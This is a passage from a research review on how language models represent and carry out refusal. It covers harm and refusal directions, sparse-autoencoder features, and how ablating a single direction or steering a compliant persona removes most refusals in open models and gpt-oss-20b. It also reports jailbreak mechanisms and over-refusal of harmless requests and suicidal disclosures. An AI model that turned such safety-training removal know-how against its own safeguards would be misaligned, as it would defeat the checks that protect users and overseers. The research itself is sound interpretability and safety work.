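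Both directions can cause refusals, so the team needed a task on which the directions would have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals.

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treated the instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It also suggests that the refusal direction may be fairly superficial, since a general preference for negative answers would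 explain its effect on this task.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal signals helps explain why models sometimes refuse harmless instructions and comply with harmful ones. When Llama 2 refused harmless instructions, its activations at the end of the instruction usually still resembled those for other harmless instructions. In many jailbreaks the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high, although prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered both. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

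Zhao and colleagues used this signal to detect successful jailbreaks. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of those based on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. For jailbreaks that inserted the request into a prepared template, the signal caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. The signal is therefore useful, but it doesn't reliably show whether a request is harmful.

### From harm features to refusal features

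If models represent harm and refusal separately, one may cause the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose features with directions close to the refusal direction, then used attribution to find the ones that most affected the start of a refusal.

They repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in every category, while others appeared in only some. The common features had more control over refusal than even a category's own features. The team therefore labelled the common ones refusal features and the rest harm features.

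Researchers tested whether harm features drive refusal features by pushing the harm features to negative values. As a control, they did the same to random sets with 100 times as many features.

| Model | Features changed | Loss of activity in refusal features | Drop in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
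| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

The large gap between the harm features and the random ones is evidence of a causal path from harm to refusal. That path partly explains how a particular danger in the prompt activates the refusal signal, which a single direction does not. About half of the refusal features' activity remained, so they must have other inputs. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* also found that some refusal features in these two models stay inactive until other features are suppressed.

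The labels are less certain than the causal link. A feature that represents harm in general would be common to all seven categories, so it would be labeled a refusal feature. The search also began with features close to the refusal direction, so it may have missed harm features that point in other directions.

Yeo and colleagues also compared plain harmful requests with versions rewritten to look harmless. When a rewritten request jailbroke Llama, the model's refusal features lost 40% of their activity and its harm features lost 10%. When it failed, the losses were 10% and 5%. The Llama results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak can weaken refusal while leaving much of the harm signal in place. In Gemma, successful jailbreaks reduced the activity of refusal features by 73% and harm features by 49%, so the separation between them is less clear.

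### Eleven kinds of refusal

The original refusal direction was derived from harmful instructions, but models also decline requests for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and advice the model isn't qualified to give. Another four concerned incomplete questions, unanswerable questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person, and the last was over-refusal.

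In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the other directions. Zhao and colleagues had reported that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk, but they studied only harmful instructions, so the two results may be compatible.

The team then added each direction while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model normally refused half of each group. The table gives the refusal rates on harmful and then harmless prompts for five of the directions.

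| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Help with crime | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete question | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, whichever kind of refusal they came from. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control for whether a model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies emphasising that the model isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion.

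The paper's phrase "nearly identical" is a little strong for these effects. When a model refuses almost every prompt, differences have little room to appear. The direction for incomplete questions also had no net effect on Qwen's refusal rates.

The results differed when the team ablated each direction and counted how many refusals disappeared across a mixed set of harmful prompts. In Gemma, ablating a direction from a single category removed at most 14.1% of refusals, while ablating one computed from prompts in all 11 categories removed 81.1%. The corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5% in Llama, and 73.5% and 87.1% in Qwen.

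A toy example shows how directions can be interchangeable when added but not when ablated. Suppose the first of three numbers determines whether a model refuses, and the other two determine the style. The direction for one kind of refusal is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for another is (1, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding either raises the first number by 1, so both cause refusals equally well.

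For a request with the activation (1, 0, 1), ablating (1, 1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so half of the refusal signal remains. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5), which removes all of it. Averaging over different kinds of refusal shrinks the part specific to each style and keeps the part they share. This may be one reason the original refusal direction worked so well, since Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from four varied datasets.

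The SAE results are consistent with this. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features that were more active on refused prompts in all 11 categories, and many others that were specific to one or a few. Some of these specific features matched a style, such as a brief "I don't understand", and others matched a subject, such as legal advice. Adding a combination of only ten features per category reproduced most of the increase in refusals in Gemma.

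The cosine similarities are weaker evidence of a core than the shared features, because the features are active on the refused prompts themselves. The team subtracted the same average of harmless prompts from ten of the category averages. If two category averages and the harmless average are unrelated and equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions that start from the harmless average have a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories share nothing.

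Joad and colleagues write that ablating the general safety direction causes safety refusals to collapse, but in Gemma it removed only 1.8% of the refusals in the mixed set. This conflict is unexplained, though the non-safety prompts in that set might account for part of it.

### Producing a harmful answer

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the ability to write a harmful answer, which a model still needs when it doesn't refuse. They examined the weights instead of the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

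Researchers estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-ranking remaining weights to zero. They changed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers under eight kinds of jailbreak. Even when the researchers had disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

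Weights chosen for one kind of harm also affected others. For example, removing the weights that supported writing malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These weights had almost no overlap with those that supported answering trivia questions. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some about personal finance.

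The experiments also showed that producing harmful content is separable from refusing to produce it, since removing the weights for either ability left the other intact. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger after losing most of their ability to answer them. Further fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored that ability, so the underlying knowledge had not disappeared.

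This narrows the original claim. Ablating the refusal direction removes an obstacle to harmful answers, but producing those answers depends on other parts of the model. Refusing and producing harmful answers are not entirely separate, however, since the increase in over-refusal suggests that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal.

Safety training seems to help create the separation. The researchers compared publicly released checkpoints from successive stages of training OLMo 3 7B, an open model. In checkpoints from before the stage that trains the model to prefer some replies over others, the apparent separation mostly disappeared when they disabled refusal. It remained in checkpoints from that stage onwards. Later checkpoints have also had more training overall, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

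Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient. A model with no other weights would not work at all.

### A compliant persona

Refusal may also depend on the persona a model has adopted. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities of −0.18 and −0.28, so adding it was not the same as subtracting the refusal direction.

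The researchers added the persona direction at layer 20 and tested the models on 313 harmful prompts. They then tried to restore refusal by also adding the refusal direction or by projecting the persona direction back out.

| Change | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
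| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Fewer refusals did not always mean more compliance. With the persona added, 56.2% of Llama's replies were degenerate (incoherent, for example), and 42.2% got around the refusal.

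Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether a refusal signal reaches the output after earlier layers have computed it. The difference in results between adding the refusal direction at layer 14 and at layer 22 supports this. Their most striking figure, the recovery to 96.8% in Llama, is weaker evidence than it looks, because they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it and so mostly undid their own change.

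In Llama, removing the persona at layer 22, two layers after it was added, still restored most refusals, so those two layers had little lasting effect. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half. Much of the persona's effect on refusal therefore seems to occur between layers 22 and 24. Removing a random direction at layer 22 didn't help, so the recovery there doesn't come from removing just any component.

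In all of these tests, researchers inserted the persona themselves. The results show that a strong persona signal can override refusal, and that the effect of the refusal direction depends on what else the model represents at the time. The tests don't measure how much personas affect refusal in ordinary conversations. To do that, researchers could find prompts on which a model takes on a compliant character without steering, remove the persona direction, and count how many refusals return.

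## How far the Claude findings match the open-model findings

Researchers who study open models have mostly looked for directions that turn refusal on or off across hundreds of prompts, while Anthropic has mostly studied the features behind a handful of individual refusals in Claude. Both sets of results are relevant to the same five claims, but the evidence is much better for some claims than for others.

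| Claim | Evidence from Claude | Evidence from open models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear features affect refusal | Changing features removed or caused refusals on a few prompts | Changing directions or features did so on large sets of prompts | Agrees |
| The model recognises harm before it refuses | Danger features feed harmful-request features, which feed refusal features | Suppressing harm features weakens refusal features | Agrees on the order, but not on what the refusal direction represents |
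| Refusal depends on one direction, or on many | Several dozen refusal features form weak clusters | Ablating one direction stops most refusals, but other directions also work | Cannot be compared directly, though the findings are compatible |
| Fine-tuning connects harm to refusal | Indirect support | Some support, but certain base models already refuse | Partly conflicts |
| In a jailbreak, the refusal fails and not the recognition of harm | Recognition came late, then Haiku continued despite strong harm signals | Harm signals often stay high while refusal signals fall | Conflicts early in Haiku's reply and agrees later |

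### Linear features that affect refusal

Raising or suppressing features changed whether Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, and Arditi and colleagues got a similar result by changing a single direction in 13 open models. The open-model results better show how reliably such changes work because they cover far more prompts. The published work on GPT-4o and Gemini does not test whether changing internal features affects refusal.

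Researchers at Alibaba have come closest to repeating Anthropic's feature experiments on open models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on chat versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. To find refusal features, they ran a model on a harmful request followed by a refusal and looked for features that were often and strongly active on the words of the refusal. Steering with some of these features pushed the models towards refusing.

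They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A feature for apologetic wording could therefore pass both the selection and the test without affecting the decision to refuse. This objection applies less to the experiment on bleach and ammonia, because Lindsey and colleagues changed features on the prompt, before Haiku had written anything.

The agreement is weaker evidence about how models represent refusal in general, because dictionary learning and subtracting one average activation from another can only produce directions. Both methods would miss any part of the mechanism that no single direction captures, so their agreement doesn't show that such parts are absent.

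### Harm before refusal

Three methods suggest that the models represent harm before refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found this order in Haiku's attribution graphs, Yeo and colleagues found it by suppressing harm features in two open models, and Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harm and refusal at different tokens.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) followed refusal through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used a tuned lens, which estimates from each layer's activations what the model would write next. On open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from about layer 11. It rose further on questions the models often refused. This fits a process with several stages. However, an average over many questions can also rise gradually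 if the model switches abruptly on each question, but at different layers.

The studies disagree about what the refusal direction represents. When the team suppressed the harmful-request features in Haiku, it gave a warning, and it wrote the advertisement only when they suppressed the more specific danger features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction found in open models may represent harm in general instead of the assistant's refusal. They also say that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than those models, so that researchers have to intervene at an earlier step. Zhao and colleagues found evidence against the harm interpretation, since adding the refusal direction generally did not make a model judge a harmless instruction to be harmful.

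Different prompts may explain part of this disagreement. Most tests on open models use plainly malicious requests, and a warning would make little sense as a reply to those.

In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues studied messages from people disclosing suicidal thoughts. These people are usually expressing distress, not asking for help with something harmful, yet the open model Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the messages, depending on the dataset. The team computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. The direction still helped predict which disclosures models would refuse, and ablating it in Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B reduced those refusals.

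The direction therefore represents more than a judgement that the user wants to do harm. It might also represent a readiness to refuse, or danger in the subject. Ablating it did not reliably make replies safer, and in several cases made them riskier. As in the bleach and ammonia example, stopping a refusal does not determine what the model will write instead.

### Many features and one effective direction

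Anthropic counted and grouped the features that influence Haiku's refusals, while Arditi and colleagues measured what happened when they removed one direction from a model. Both findings could be true of the same model. The following illustration uses invented vectors.

Suppose three refusal features each write a vector of length 1. Each vector extends 0.6 along an axis s that all three share, and 0.8 along a private axis of its own. All the axes are at right angles:

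v₁ = 0.6s + 0.8p₁

v₂ = 0.6s + 0.8p₂

v₃ = 0.6s + 0.8p₃

Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.36, so a researcher comparing them would see three loosely related features. Averaging them keeps the whole shared part but divides each private part by three:

mean = 0.6s + 0.27p₁ + 0.27p₂ + 0.27p₃

The mean has a length of about 0.76, and its cosine similarity with the shared axis is 0.6 / 0.76, or 0.79. Ablating the mean's direction removes about 57% of each vector's squared length. That 57% includes everything the vector had along the shared axis. Ablating v₁ instead does much less to the other two vectors:

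| Direction ablated | Squared length removed from v₂ | Part of v₂ left along the shared axis |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of all three | 57% | None |
| v₁ alone | 13% | 64% |

If refusal in later layers depends only on the shared axis, ablating the mean stops every refusal. The remaining 43% of each vector might affect the tone of the reply or the reason given. But if later layers can also produce a refusal from the private axes, ablating the mean will leave some refusals in place. The weak clusters in Haiku do not show which is the case.

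The choice of prompts also matters, because a difference between averages gives more weight to features that are more active on the researchers' prompts. In the example, if v₁ supplies 80% of the average and the others 10% each, ablating that average leaves v₂ with 46% of its shared part. Joad and colleagues saw this kind of variation in Qwen 7B. With one way of sampling prompts, ablating the resulting direction removed between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals, depending on the random seed.

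*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* found something similar in one open model, where most of a circuit's effect on refusal ran through a single coordinate. Lindsey and colleagues compare refusal in Haiku to a funnel, in which many harm features feed a few general ones, but they leave open how narrow it gets. It might end in one yes-or-no choice or in a larger set of directions that represent different reasons to refuse.

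In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) looked for a direction that represents the decision to refuse separately from harm. Kwon made small open models begin their replies by complying. The models still refused some harmful requests but not others, so Kwon could compare the two outcomes among requests that were all harmful. In the Qwen models, no single direction distinguished the outcomes well, but a probe that could combine many directions did better at every model size tested. In SmolLM2, a model from another family, one direction was essentially enough.

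Kwon's result is compatible with the original ablation result. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so their direction can include information about harm that Kwon's comparison holds constant. Kwon's sample was also small, and the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses all the information the probe combines. Still, Kwon's result is a reason to doubt that one direction fully describes the decision.

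### The role of fine-tuning

Some open-model evidence fits Anthropic's hypothesis that fine-tuning connects existing harm categories to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harm signal hardly changed, as expected if fine-tuning mainly changes how the model uses that signal. But *Base LLMs refuse too* reports refusals in models that haven't been fine-tuned for chat, so the connection can't always begin with that fine-tuning.

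The SAEs that He and colleagues trained for Qwen3 used only educational web text, yet some of their features could still steer a model towards refusing. This complicates Anthropic's argument, which relies on finding very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. Anthropic's finding still allows for some refusal features, and the Qwen3 features may concern apologetic wording more than refusal itself. But the Qwen3 result adds to the doubt about whether a dictionary's training text can show when the model learned a feature.

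Fine-tuning also varies widely. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied two models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 outputs from its larger model R1, with no documented safety training of their own. For some prompts, replacing the opening sentence of a model's written reasoning with one that meant nearly the same thing could change whether it refused. The same openings had broadly similar effects in both models. The researchers suggest that the smaller models inherited these links between openings and refusal from R1, but they did not test R1.

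If that is right, a model can learn to refuse by imitating another model's text. Such a model might rely on cues in the wording that a model trained directly on safety judgements would not use. Anthropic's hypothesis about Haiku could therefore be correct without applying to models that learned to refuse by imitation.

### What fails in a jailbreak

Haiku showed only weak internal signs of harm when it began answering the disguised request. In many of the jailbreaks Zhao and colleagues studied, by contrast, the harm signal stayed high while the refusal signal fell. Both results can hold if jailbreaks work in different ways, and the Haiku prompt worked partly by hiding the dangerous word.

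The findings match more closely later in Haiku's reply. Once Haiku had restated the request, its harm-related features were strongly active, but it kept going until the end of the sentence. Kwon also found a strong harm signal on requests that the open models went on to comply with. As Kwon points out, that signal came from the end of the prompt, before the reply could weaken it, so the informative result is that it was already strong at that point.

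Epifantsev and colleagues provide better evidence that a competing task can prevent a refusal. The models they tested refused many hazardous questions in open-ended form but almost none in multiple-choice form. For the open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions of those questions, it was less than 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

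The team then disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of a refusal's first word rose from less than 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the probability of the correct letter fell only from 77% to about 64%, so these heads account for only part of the effect. The results for Qwen3 were weaker.

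Lindsey and colleagues proposed that a similar competition occurs in Haiku, between refusing and finishing a grammatical sentence. They did not report a comparable test of the features that keep the sentence going.

### Differences that confound the comparison

Any difference between Haiku and an open model in these experiments may come from the methods rather than the models. Anthropic's team set a feature to −3 times its value, which adds a signal in the opposite direction, while directional ablation only removes the signal along a direction. The strength needed to change a reply therefore can't be compared directly between the two methods.

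The number of prompts also differs. Arditi and colleagues tested 100 harmful instructions, while the most detailed analysis of a Claude refusal covers a single prompt about an advertisement. The published graphs were chosen from cases where the method worked. *CRaFT* (2026) notes that circuit tracing has mostly examined individual prompts, often with human labelling, which makes it less suited to choosing features for steering at scale. *CRaFT* uses cross-layer transcoders to select refusal features by their role in a circuit.

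The models also differ in size and safety training, and Anthropic has not published the details needed to match them. Because all these factors vary together, no one can tell which of them explains a difference between Haiku and an open model such as Llama.

Researchers can remove much of this confusion by applying both methods to the same open model, as Goel and colleagues did in their study of suicidal disclosures. They tested the refusal direction and also built attribution graphs with transcoders, had a language model label the influential features, and merged the graphs into concepts shared across many responses. Merging addresses one weakness of the Haiku graphs, which each explain one token on one prompt. It can also hide differences between responses, so a merged graph may describe a path that no single response follows in full.

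### OpenAI's open model and larger systems

The difference between open and closed models is smaller for gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, trained it and then released the weights. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI used the same family of reinforcement learning techniques as it did for its closed model o3. It also trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about written safety policies before answering.

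In gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has a bank of smaller networks called experts in place of one MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, computed a refusal direction from the difference between average activations and subtracted it from the residual stream. They tested 100 harmful instructions with three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with human raters 85% of the time.

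| System prompt | Full answers without steering | Full answers with steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 94% |
| Short instruction to refuse | 0% | 66% |
| Longer safety guidelines | 0% | 83% |

One direction can therefore remove most refusals in a model whose safety training resembles that of a closed GPT model. The team also computed directions from individual experts in gpt-oss-20b and two other models. On average, a direction from one expert had 78% of the full effect when the team searched for the best place to apply it, and 54% when they applied it only at the layer and token that worked best for the whole residual stream.

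These results suggest that refusal has no single location in the models. Much of the signal also bypasses the experts, especially when the system prompt contains instructions to behave safely. With the longer guidelines, a direction from one expert at the fixed location produced only 16% of the full effect in gpt-oss-20b. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries the influence of the system prompt, but they did not isolate attention. If Haiku works similarly, its attribution graphs could miss part of a refusal that depends on a system prompt, because the graphs treat attention as fixed.

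Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation increased harmful compliance in gpt-oss-20b and three other reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. But it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Marbut and colleagues used different interventions, prompts and judges, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable. They chose directions that disturbed the next-word probabilities as little as possible, but this is a much narrower check than a full set of reasoning problems.

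Reasoning also changes where researchers have to look for the decision to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each piece. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. When they held the reasoning fixed, the scores for gpt-oss-20b's answers had an average standard deviation of only 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused. For some prompts, different reasoning led to opposite outcomes. The first word of the final answer is therefore a poor place to start tracing, because much of what determines the outcome is already in the reasoning. Haiku had no such reasoning before the "I" that Anthropic's team traced.

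A single direction evidently still affects refusal in a larger model with a different architecture. Arditi and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion weights. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) describes a single-direction attack on a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion weights and several parallel residual streams. Ablating a random direction at right angles to the chosen one left refusal unchanged, so general damage to the model does not explain the result.

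A large model could have one direction whose loss stops most refusals and many others that also influence them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that cones with more dimensions held up better in larger models, and Kwon found that larger Qwen models still spread the decision to refuse over several directions.

### Carrying open-model findings over to closed models

There are good reasons to expect similar mechanisms in closed models. The refusal direction has appeared in models from several companies, including OpenAI, that differ in size and in kind of safety training. Closed models are also transformers that learn to predict text before developers train them to refuse. And Anthropic found that harm features precede refusal features in Haiku, using a method very different from subtracting averages.

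The main reason for caution in applying open-model findings to Claude is that open models differ from one another. Joad and colleagues found that directions from a single kind of refusal could remove many refusals in Qwen but very few in Gemma. If two open families differ this much, a result from one is weak evidence about Claude. The reasoning models add another difference, and Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that findings from models trained on another model's outputs may not transfer to models trained in other ways.

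Marbut and colleagues also assume that gpt-oss-20b, their stand-in for OpenAI's closed models, shares key alignment properties with them. They call this a reasonable expectation but could not check it. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b differently because anyone can download and alter it. It is also a small model by current standards.

Two of the open-model findings have some support inside closed models. Probes can detect harm-related information in Claude and Gemini, and the Haiku experiments give some evidence that recognising danger leads to refusal. It is much less certain that ablating one direction would stop most of Claude's refusals while leaving its other abilities intact. The open-model results make this plausible but can't confirm it.

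### The missing test on Claude

Repeating the difference-between-averages procedure on Haiku would be the direct test, but the Sonnet and Haiku studies do not report doing so. The open-model studies cannot provide the result, and Yamaguchi and colleagues list the lack of proprietary models among their limitations. Anthropic has the access needed to run the test.

Anthropic's researchers could compute Haiku's refusal direction, ablate it, and count how often the model refuses new harmful requests. Ablating a random direction would show whether the effect was specific to the refusal direction, and testing Haiku on ordinary tasks would show what else it had lost. Because results can depend so much on the sample of prompts, they should compute the direction from several samples before concluding that it has little effect.

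Anthropic could also combine this test with its existing feature dictionary by calculating how much of each refusal feature's output vector lies along the refusal direction. If the features in every cluster had a component along that direction, and ablating it stopped nearly all refusals, Haiku would resemble the three-vector example. If some clusters still produced refusals after the ablation, Haiku would have more than one effective control over refusal.

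If Haiku wrote the bleach and ammonia advertisement without a warning after the ablation, the direction would probably represent danger as well as refusal. If it wrote a warning instead, the direction would look more specific to refusing. Asking which sport Michael Batkin plays would test whether the same direction controls refusals unrelated to harm. If it does, Haiku should stop apologising and make up an answer, as it did when the team suppressed its "can't answer" features.
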